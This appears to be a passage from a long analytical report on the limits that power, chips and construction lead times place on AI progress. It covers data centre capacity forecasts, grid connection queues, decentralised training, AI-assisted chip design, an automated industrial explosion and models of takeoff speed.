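Power reaches the site through high-voltage lines or from generators next door. Even the highest-capacity American lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, which limits how large a campus can grow without new transmission. AI data centres also put unusual strain on a grid. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that their demand can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so many will need batteries to smooth it.

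### Present use and forecasts to 2030

Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was the largest AI data centre by power in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, was second at 946 MW, and Abilene was third at 824 MW. Cooling and other overheads would add 20% to 40% to these figures. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In April 2026 it reported that 0.6 gigawatts (GW) was running at Abilene, then corrected this to 0.3 GW within a week.

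All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculates this by multiplying the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 for overheads. The IEA instead measures the electricity consumed by all data centres, including those not used for AI. It expects this to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (an average of 55 GW) to 950 in 2030 (108 GW), when it would be about 3% of the world's electricity. It expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period.

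Epoch AI's projections are much higher. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. The forecasts of chip production discussed earlier imply even higher demand. The table assumes that new chips in 2025 needed 1,200 watts per H100-equivalent, the same as those at Abilene, and that efficiency improves by 40% a year, the recent rate according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

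| Yearly growth in new compute | Chips at end of 2030 (H100-equivalents) | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.2 billion | 640 GW |
| 2.1× | 1 billion | 340 GW |
| 1.9× | 700 million | 240 GW |
| 1.5× | 280 million | 130 GW |

The IEA expects electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. If the world's 30 GW of AI capacity grew at the same rate, it would reach only 90 GW. The IEA's forecast and TSMC's forecast of its own AI sales, which underlies the second row, are therefore unlikely to both be right unless chip efficiency improves much faster or chips spend much of their time idle. The IEA's forecast also implies that growth in these data centres' electricity use will slow sharply, from 50% in 2025 to an average of about 25% a year over the following five years. The agency says that shortages throughout the supply chain, including of chips, have made faster growth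 less likely before 2030, and that demand could be higher afterwards.

The 640 GW in the top row would be hard to achieve anywhere. Running it continuously would take about 18% of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use in 2030.

### Grid queues, turbines and voters

Many people in the industry expect electricity to limit AI progress, and their best evidence is the long wait to connect to the grid. Before a power plant or data centre can connect to an American grid, the grid operator simulates its effect on the network, and the utility builds any upgrades the simulation shows are needed. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median wait for a power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were asking to connect to the main Texas grid, where the highest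 demand ever served is 85.9 GW.

Most of these projects will never be built. Joining the connection queue costs little, so developers apply before they have customers, or submit requests at several sites for the same project. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of connection requests since 2000. Each withdrawal can delay other projects, because the grid operator may have to redo its studies of projects later in the queue.

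Developers can avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own power, usually from natural gas. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will do this. But orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. The IEA calculates that a site without a grid connection must install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. The agency doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster when many developers want it at once, and expects it to supply only 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030.

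Local opposition is growing too. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Voters sided against data centres in 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). They were angry about utility bills and pollution, and Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) describes a campaign that Black environmental organisers have waged for years.

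A few dozen towns can't stop a national building programme, because developers can build elsewhere, but state governments could do much more. The most important result in Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, is probably the one in Texas. During the campaign, Gina Hinojosa, now the governor-elect, called on her opponent to impose a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. Texas has three of the seven Stargate sites and 4.4 GW of the programme's planned 9.6 GW. However, the proposal is still far from becoming law, and Hinojosa has yet to take office.

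### What developers can pay for

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that companies willing to buy the chips for a frontier data centre will also pay whatever the power costs. The chips cost about ten times as much as the power, so tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost by only 18%.

A data centre costs about $29 billion per gigawatt to build and equip, according to Epoch AI (2025). A year of electricity for a 1 GW site would cost $1.4 billion, even at the 16 cents per kilowatt-hour that American households pay on average. The accelerators for such a site cost about $15 billion, and each year a dollar buys about 1.32 times as much computing as the year before, so leaving them idle for a year would waste around $3.6 billion of their value, more than twice the electricity bill. A developer should therefore be willing to pay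 several times the usual price for electricity that arrives a year sooner.

When SpaceXAI, then called xAI, opened its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. It got the data centre running in 122 days. Ostrovsky describes how nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighbourhoods then spiked. Such episodes help explain opposition to later projects.

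There are three main ways to get more power, and each has limits:

- **Gas.** The manufacturers GE Vernova and Siemens plan to make more than 200 GW of turbines between them by 2030. After allowing for the IEA's spare capacity, these could run about 120 to 155 GW of data centres if AI companies bought every one. Small turbines based on jet engines arrive 18 to 24 months after the order, and large efficient ones take 36 to 48 months.
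- **Solar power with batteries.** The United States installed about 40 GW of solar panels in 2024. Because the sun doesn't always shine, Epoch AI divides solar capacity by five, so five years at that rate would support about 40 GW of data centres. A single 1 GW site would need about 150 square kilometres of panels, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. One study finds enough suitable land in the American Southwest for over 1,000 GW of data centres that don't use the grid, each built in about two years. But in December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no gigawatt site that planned to run mainly on solar power.
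- **Flexible use of the grid.** Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so most of the time they have power to spare. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, spread over about 85 hours, existing American grids could supply another 76 GW. Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee. Epoch AI warns that nobody has tried this on anything like that scale.

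Epoch AI concludes that these sources could together meet US demand of 100 GW by 2030, and that power problems will delay construction by months rather than years.

The cost argument is convincing for a single project, because a rich buyer can outbid a utility for a turbine or move to a remote site with its own generators. It is weaker for the whole industry, because high prices immediately change who gets the existing turbines, but making more takes years. Adding 100 GW in the United States looks feasible on Epoch AI's figures, although much of it depends on the untested flexible connections. The figures don't show where 340 GW or more would come from worldwide by 2030.

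So far, electricity has probably delayed individual sites more than it has limited total data centre capacity. Chip buyers have bid up the price of memory several times over, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected to lack the electricity to run the chips.

### Do lead times grow with the size of the project?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow because larger projects take longer. It estimated how long a laboratory has to wait at each level of investment:

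| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Because the returns on AI are uncertain, Epoch AI expected investors to wait for the results of each expansion before paying for the next. Longer lead times therefore slow the growth of compute. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, someone would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay this until around 2035.

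Epoch AI gave three data centres as examples, and all three have moved on since:

| Data centre | What Epoch AI wrote in 2025 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Built in 122 days; the largest AI supercomputer, at about 300 MW | SpaceXAI passed a gigawatt at its successor, Colossus 2, within about 20 months of starting |
| Abilene | 1.2 GW due in 2026, two years after work began | About 1.15 GW in November 2026, two and a half years after work began |
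| Meta's Hyperion | More than 1.5 GW due in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of 4 to 5 years | First 1.7 GW due in early 2028, about three years after work began |

The totals for Colossus 2 and Abilene are Epoch AI's estimates for their computing equipment plus 40%. Hyperion's date is still a forecast, and Epoch AI expected no chips to be running there before December 2026. Other large sites have kept a similar pace. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range for gigawatt sites as just over one year to about 3.6 years. None of these times exceeds the 2025 estimates, and the forecast for Hyperion is about two years shorter.

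Investors have funded new data centres before seeing results from earlier ones. Developers started work on the other six Stargate sites between mid-2025 and early 2026, when Abilene had at most 0.3 GW running. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and should spend about 75% more in 2026. If projects overlap like this, a two-year lead time forces developers to order two years ahead but doesn't slow growth. The leading laboratories' compute has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold annual growth rate that Epoch AI expected to decline.

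However, the plans for the next two years show signs of a slowdown. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expected it to grow from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 to 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028, which is a doubling about every ten months. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but the largest planned site implies a doubling only about every 16 months until mid-2028. A project that has not yet started could still beat these dates, but it would have to be among the fastest ever built.

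Long lead times matter most when demand rises unexpectedly. If AI suddenly became much better at research, a laboratory could use the data centres it had already ordered, but a new gigawatt site would take at least another year.

### The 2024 forecast

The most detailed forecast of the limits on AI training dates from 2024. Epoch AI asked whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. For each limit it estimated the largest run possible in 2030:

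| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus of 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many American sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Minimum time per training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The estimate for a single campus has held up well. The largest sites now run at about 1.2 to 1.3 GW in total, and Fairwater Wisconsin should reach about 2.7 GW in 2028. But the national estimate looks much too low. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to have about 30 GW by 2030, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. The world's AI chips already needed 30 GW by the end of 2025, a large share of it in the United States, and the forecast for America in 2030 is now up to 100 GW.

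Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the plans of utilities, which expected data centre demand to grow 10% to 17% a year. Those plans reflected what customers had asked for, and customers soon asked for far more. The IEA's forecast could also prove too low, although there is less room for that than in 2024 because turbine makers' order books are full. So far, chips seem to have run short before power, the opposite of what Epoch AI expected.

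A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP still looks possible by 2030, but perhaps not at one site. Epoch AI calculated that a 5 GW campus could complete it in just over 300 days. Developers may not want to wait that long, because faster algorithmic progress makes long runs less worthwhile. Finishing in 90 days would take about 17 GW, six times the planned size of Fairwater Wisconsin. If a software intelligence explosion sped up algorithmic progress and laboratories still wanted runs of the same size, they could therefore need more power at once.

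### Splitting training across sites

A laboratory can avoid the limit on a single campus by dividing a training run among several. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of text. The sites then combine their proposed corrections, update their copies and start the next batch together.

In a study of decentralised training, Epoch AI worked out what a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States would require. It chose sites near gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each. One plant, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year, because it runs only when demand peaks. A 4,800 km ring of optical fibre would connect the sites.

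The example run trains a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each of 1.8 million steps. A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. Sending the corrections takes longer because there are so many. With a connection of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Even if every site stopped computing during each exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

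Nobody has trained a model this way on such a scale. Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and Google split a Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings. Microsoft and Google are also building connected gigawatt sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Using more sites adds engineering work and equipment that can fail, so Epoch AI expects developers to build the largest campuses they can and split runs only when they have to.

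Splitting a run across sites doesn't reduce the total power it needs. The 23 sites would still use 10 GW, and plants that now run for a few days a year would have to burn gas all year. The developer would also need permission from 23 communities instead of one, though it could replace any that refused. Utilities may prefer the arrangement, because a few hundred megawatts at each site is easier to supply and to sell to someone else if an AI company goes bankrupt.

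Most of the computing in AI research doesn't need a giant campus. Small experiments fit in ordinary data centres, and automated researchers can run on chips anywhere with a good connection. During reasoning training, a model's attempts at a task can run at separate sites. Limits on campus size therefore constrain the largest pretraining runs much more than they constrain automated research, which depends mainly on the total supply of chips and power.

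## Whether AI can expand its own supply of hardware

If chips and power limit AI progress, AI might ease the limit by helping to increase the supply of both. It can earn money to buy hardware, improve chip designs, and eventually run the factories and power plants. Earning money to buy hardware is the fastest of these routes, and building new factories takes the longest.

Forethought describes two kinds of intelligence explosion besides the software kind. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also designs better chips, which existing factories make. In a full-stack explosion, AI also expands production by building more chip factories and everything they depend on. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could keep accelerating by itself: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Production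 probably gets the highest odds because it doesn't need new ideas, which usually get harder to find. A second factory makes about as much as the first.

### The revenue loop

AI companies already use revenue from better models to buy more hardware. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing about eightfold a year. Most of that acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue roughly tripled in three months. Todd doubts this can last, because there isn't enough compute to serve so many customers. Investment is growing more slowly, from a much larger base. The IEA forecasts that investment by the largest technology companies will grow by about 75% in 2026.

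Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already works for individual companies, which can buy more chips without much affecting the price. The industry as a whole can't do that when factories are full. Suppose the quantity of chips that manufacturers supply rises with the η power of the price. Doubling total spending then multiplies the quantity by

2^(η/(1+η))

Doubling spending buys 88% more chips if the price elasticity of supply (η) is 10, but only 41% more if η is 1, because more of the money goes into higher prices. In the memory shortage of 2026, DRAM buyers spent several times as much for about 4% more memory. That implies an η of about 0.03, at which doubling spending buys 2% more memory.

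By outbidding makers of phones and computers, AI companies increased their supply of hardware faster than manufacturers added capacity. Once AI uses most of the supply, companies with more revenue will be able to increase the total quantity of hardware only as fast as manufacturers can add capacity.

Rental prices also suggest that spending on compute has been growing faster than supply. The price of renting a given amount of compute used to fall about 30% a year, but by the spring of 2026 it had risen about 30% in four months, according to Todd. An H100 rented for around $2 an hour and could do the work of about ten GPT-5-level workers. If AI could fully replace a remote employee, Todd expects the rent to rise towards a typical American white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. AI revenue could then multiply without any increase in the number of chips.

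For one company, the first turn of the revenue loop can take days or weeks if it rents chips that somebody else would have used. It takes a few months if TSMC has to switch a production line from phone processors to AI chips, and several years if TSMC has to build a new factory. Investors already shorten the wait by paying before the revenue arrives, so a sudden rise in revenue might add less to investment than one would expect from the loop alone.

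### AI-designed chips

AI has helped design parts of commercial chips for several years. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system later called AlphaChip could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as engineers did. Google has used it for several generations of its TPU chips. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found that older methods did about as well. Google replied that the San Diego researchers had not trained AlphaChip in advance, as its own engineers had.

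AI has also improved smaller parts of chips. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to design arithmetic circuits, one of which took up 25% less area than a standard design tool's version. Its Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 copies of these AI-designed circuits. In 2025, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a matrix multiplication circuit, and Google adopted the simplification for an upcoming TPU. These results show that AI can improve real chips, but they are weak evidence of how fast it could improve a whole chip.

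The history of chip research is more encouraging. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort on chips had grown about 7% a year since 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a return to research of about 5, well above the threshold of 1 at which software progress could sustain itself. If AI did the research and chips kept improving this readily, each improvement would support several times the research needed for the next.

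Past returns can't continue indefinitely, because every operation needs some energy. The accelerators at Abilene use about 1,230 watts each and can do 5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so one operation takes about 2.5 × 10^−13 joules. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. If an operation in an ordinary circuit erases a thousand bits, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−18 joules, about 85,000 times less than current chips use.

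Practical limits on energy efficiency are much closer than the theoretical limit, because transistors need far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and moving data along wires takes energy too. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that CMOS, the transistor technology in all today's chips, could become about 200 times as efficient as it was in 2023. If efficiency has since improved by 40% a year, it could still improve by a factor of about 70. That would take 13 years at the same rate, or about 15 months if AI made progress ten times as fast. Going further would require a different kind of computer, perhaps one whose circuits avoid erasing information.

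Factories could not keep up with designs that improved so quickly. Even if AI finished a design instantly, the manufacturer would still have to prepare masks (the templates for printing circuits), make and test sample chips, correct any faults, and then produce the chips in volume. The first round of new chips would therefore take around a year if the design suits an existing manufacturing process. If it needs a new process, TSMC's current pace suggests five to seven years. AI would probably shorten process development less than design, because engineers can simulate a circuit but have to test a new process on real wafers. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expects a similar pattern across science, with the greatest acceleration where reasoning or simulation is enough and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

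Better chips also take time to make a difference, because they add to the existing stock without improving it. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers will sell about 81 million H100-equivalents in 2027, and the world's stock will reach about 134 million. If AI doubled the performance of every chip sold that year, the stock would reach about 215 million, or 60% more. A software improvement that doubled efficiency would double the output of all chips at once, old and new.

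### The industrial explosion

In the production loop, AI and robots build factories, power plants, mines and more robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that an economy run this way could double its output roughly every year. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do any human cognitive work but that technology otherwise stops improving.

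He argues that such an AI could also do physical work. People have operated machinery by remote control since the 1940s, for example to handle radioactive material, so machines with a competent operator can already do skilled jobs. Robots would also be cheap, because a humanoid robot needs roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. If it costs $30,000 to make and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, it does about $263,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

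Once labour is no longer scarce, growth depends on how fast machines and buildings can produce more machines and buildings. Suppose $100 worth of them can produce $90 worth of new ones in a year, along with the materials and energy this requires, while $10 worth wears out. If all the new ones are put to use immediately, the stock grows at 80% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about ten months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and because there would be no workers for extra factories.

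Binder gets his figure from American government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first instalment of his longer analysis, combines these tables with data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. John von Neumann's method gives the fastest rate at which such a system can grow. If factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, Binder's automated economy grows at 79% a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects and factories run only at today's intensity, the economy still doubles in just over two years.

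Several changes would alter this rate:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods, everything reinvested | about 1 year |
| Half of output goes to consumption | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear replace fossil fuels at today's costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Production methods adapted to cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which lets each industry use the cheapest method from any period since 1947, including old ones that needed a lot of labour.

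The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after full automation, and again two years after that. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The first cycle of the production loop would therefore take roughly two to five years, depending on whether it involves building a robot factory or doubling the power grid.

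Even the mature rate is not especially fast compared with the growth in AI hardware sales, which have been doubling about every nine months. An economy that doubled every year would not by itself speed up that growth, but it would let it continue once AI was already using most of the chip factories and a large share of investment.

### Mines, building sites and permits

Mining would get more expensive as an expanding economy used up the best deposits. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the economy's first several doublings. But mining is about 1% of output, so this would lower the growth rate by only about two percentage points. Oil is the exception, because using today's methods to build enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. This is one reason Binder also calculates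 growth without fossil fuels.

Construction delays matter more, because resources tied up in an unfinished factory produce nothing. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much. If growth without delays would be 80% a year, and all new equipment takes τ years to start producing, the growth rate g satisfies (ignoring wear)

g = 0.8 × e^(−gτ)

| Delay before new equipment produces anything | Doubling time |
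|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| 3 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 17 months |
| 2 years | 22 months |
| 4 years | 31 months |

Binder expects construction of buildings to add an effective delay of two to three months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and he thinks robots working around the clock could build most structures in three to six months. Materials go in gradually, so the average component sits unused for only half that time.

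In a discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a commenter argues that chip production could be the main bottleneck, because the industry is so complex and its lead times so long that extra money may not speed it up. Binder replies that semiconductors are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip factories at once. He adds that he has not studied the industry in detail.

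His reply is reasonable for the economy as a whole but less reassuring for AI progress, which depends on chips. If a chip factory takes four years to build and output has to double every year, the industry must always have 15 times its existing capacity under construction. If construction took three months, it would need only 19% of existing capacity under construction. An automated economy could perhaps build 15 times its capacity at once, but the suppliers of lithography machines and other specialised tools would have to expand just as far ahead. Robots would help much more by shortening construction time than by allowing more factories to be built at once.

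Robots also cannot speed up permission to build. In the simplified calculation above, adding a one-year permit delay to every project would lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to 18. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because a state or country that refused would see its neighbours grow richer. American voters' opposition to data centres suggests that many places would refuse at first. His argument is also weaker for advanced chips than for robots or steel, because few places have the expertise to make advanced chips and a handful of governments could therefore hold up the whole loop.

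Another reason some economists expect slow growth is that production may depend on "weak links", tasks that are hard to automate and that nothing else can replace. Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation had contributed to American growth over 70 years, and used the results to simulate what AI might do. According to Bayesian Investor's summary of Jones's argument in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), only about 2% of tasks move from people to machines each year, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is just 0.2.

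Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can do the ones that remain. If one task in 20 still needs people, all the workers can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before workers run short. With equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.2, the CES formula implies that output could rise to at most about 42 times today's level if everyone can move, but only 2.1 times if nobody can. The true ceiling would depend on which tasks were left, since many people could learn to fit pipes but few could learn to maintain a lithography machine. Bayesian Investor thinks general-purpose robots would take over the last tasks too, and then the elasticity would no longer matter.

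The two sides largely agree about the physical capacity of factories. They disagree about how soon machines will be able to do everything that factories need, and the government tables can't settle that. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

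### Loops that fade alone but accelerate together

Forethought thinks overall AI progress is more likely to accelerate than any single feedback loop, because the loops reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions for this acceleration. In its model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research.

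The calculation starts with a table of elasticities, which record how much 1% more of one thing adds to the yearly improvement in another. Take a simple case with only software and hardware:

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% more hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in software | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| Yearly improvement in hardware | +0.4% | +0.7% |

With hardware fixed, doubling the quality of software multiplies its yearly improvement by 2^0.7, or 1.62. The improvement less than doubles while the software doubles, so the growth rate falls by 19%. Hardware growth would also slow if only hardware improved. But if both double, the yearly improvement in each is multiplied by 2^(0.7 + 0.4), or 2.14. This is more than double, so both growth rates rise by about 7%.

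The number 1.1 in this example is the table's dominant eigenvalue, which gives the combined strength of all the loops once software and hardware have settled into stable proportions. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. When each of the two loops would fade alone, growth accelerates only if the product of the two cross-effects (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) exceeds the product of the two loops' shortfalls from 1 (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If each cross-effect were 0.25, their product would be 0.06 and progress would fade. If better software did nothing for hardware, progress would fade no matter how much better hardware improved software.

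Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI and the money it earns. The strengths of the software loop and of the loops through revenue, compute and data must add up to more than 1. Their survey-based estimates put the software loop at about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply another 0.44. Whether they do is unknown, because the calculation needs five more elasticities, including how much a more capable model adds to revenue. It also assumes that 1% more output leads to 1% more investment in hardware and data, but when factories are full, part of the money only raises prices. If investment rose by only 0.5%, the economic loops would have to be twice as strong.

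In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years, meaning that growth becomes infinite in the equations. Bottlenecks do not prevent this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, which is the same condition on which Binder and Jones differ.

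An eigenvalue above 1 means that growth will eventually accelerate, but it doesn't show when. Software can double within months while hardware takes years, so progress could slow before the loops begin to reinforce each other. In the example, ten doublings of software on fixed hardware would cut software's growth rate to an eighth of its initial value. Each later doubling of hardware would raise that rate by about a third.

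## How fast takeoff would be under different constraints

A shortage of compute slows AI progress in two ways. Developers have less compute for training, and they can run fewer experiments, so they find better algorithms more slowly. How much each effect matters depends on how fast algorithms are improving.

### A worked year

Suppose compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 9.9-fold. Because the two factors multiply, we can add their logarithms. Compute contributes ln 3.3 = 1.19 and algorithms contribute ln 3 = 1.10, which makes 2.29 for a normal year. If algorithms improve f times as fast as usual, one calendar year brings

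(1.19 + 1.10 × f) / 2.29

years of normal progress. With compute frozen, the 1.19 disappears.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Compute keeps growing | Compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 2× | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 10× | 5.3 years | 4.8 years |

If algorithms improve ten times as fast as normal, one year brings more than five years of progress at the normal pace, and freezing compute removes only half a year of that. If a shortage of experiments limits the software speed-up to a factor of two, one year brings 1.5 years of progress, and freezing compute as well would return the pace to about normal. The biggest question is therefore how much experiments limit the pace of software progress.

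The frozen column is optimistic because it assumes the tenfold pace would hold without more compute. In Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress rises with the 0.45 power of experiment compute. If the tenfold pace depended on experiment compute growing 3.3-fold during the year, a freeze would slow the pace from 10 to about 5.8 by the end of the year. The total would then be 3.7 years of progress instead of 4.8. It could be lower still if some algorithms help only at larger scale. If a freeze lengthened the halving time of training compute from 7 months to 13, as in Forethought's earlier estimate, the 4.8 years would fall to 2.6.

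Compute matters less if normal algorithmic progress is faster. If it is tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the figures in the bottom row become 6.9 and 6.6 years.

### Crossing a gap in effective compute

Davidson's 2023 model estimates the pace of software progress instead of assuming it. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, including some in AI research and chip design, which makes effective compute grow faster. The length of takeoff, from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, depends on how much additional effective compute is needed to get from one to the other and how quickly developers can supply it.

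Suppose the second kind needs 10,000 times as much as the first. At the normal rates in the worked year, developers would cross this gap in four years, or in 8.4 years if compute did not grow. Help from AI shortens both times, and the central estimate in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* was about three years.

The estimate depends heavily on how much training compute the most capable AI requires. When Davidson assumed a requirement of about 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, well below his median, he put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at about 40%, and in under three years at about 70%. One probable reason is that developers can still raise their spending quickly as they approach a low requirement. If the requirement is so high that they already spend a large share of world output on chips, another tenfold increase in compute has to come from better chips and more factories.

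Some of the model's inputs have proved more accurate than others. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander found that forecasts by Cotra and Davidson were close on companies' willingness to spend and the price of compute, but far too low on algorithms, which improved by 200% a year rather than the predicted 30%. He traces Cotra's figure mainly to one study of AlexNet. The criticism may fit her earlier work better than Davidson's, since the compute-centric slides already used 2.5-fold a year.

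Underestimating algorithmic progress by that much makes chips look more important than they are. Freezing compute for the year in the worked example would leave 18% of normal progress if algorithms improved by only 30% a year, but 48% if they improved threefold.

### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

Davidson's 2023 model covered spending, hardware research and the gradual automation of work. The newer model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which he developed with Houlden, leaves out all growth in compute to study software more closely. It starts when AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. Four quantities determine what happens next:

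| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| Return to research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of normal AI progress | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when labour doubles (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

Forethought counts software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as twice as many copies of the AI would. It assumes that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure. An eightfold speed-up cuts that to 11 days. If r is the return to research, each doubling then changes the time needed for the next one by a factor of

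2^(p(1/r − 1))

At the median values, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. However, Forethought assumes that r falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software, so progress slows down once r drops below 1.

Forethought attributes half of past AI progress to software. Ten years' worth of software progress in one year therefore counts as five years of overall progress, and the distance of 11 years to the limits amounts to 88 doublings. Running the equations for twelve months with p = 0.3 gives these results:

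| Initial software speed-up | Initial return to research | Overall progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2 | 1.1 years |
| 8× | 0.6 | 1.5 years |
| 8× | 1.2 | 4.4 years |
| 8× | 2.4 | about 10 years |
| 32× | 1.2 | 6.7 years |

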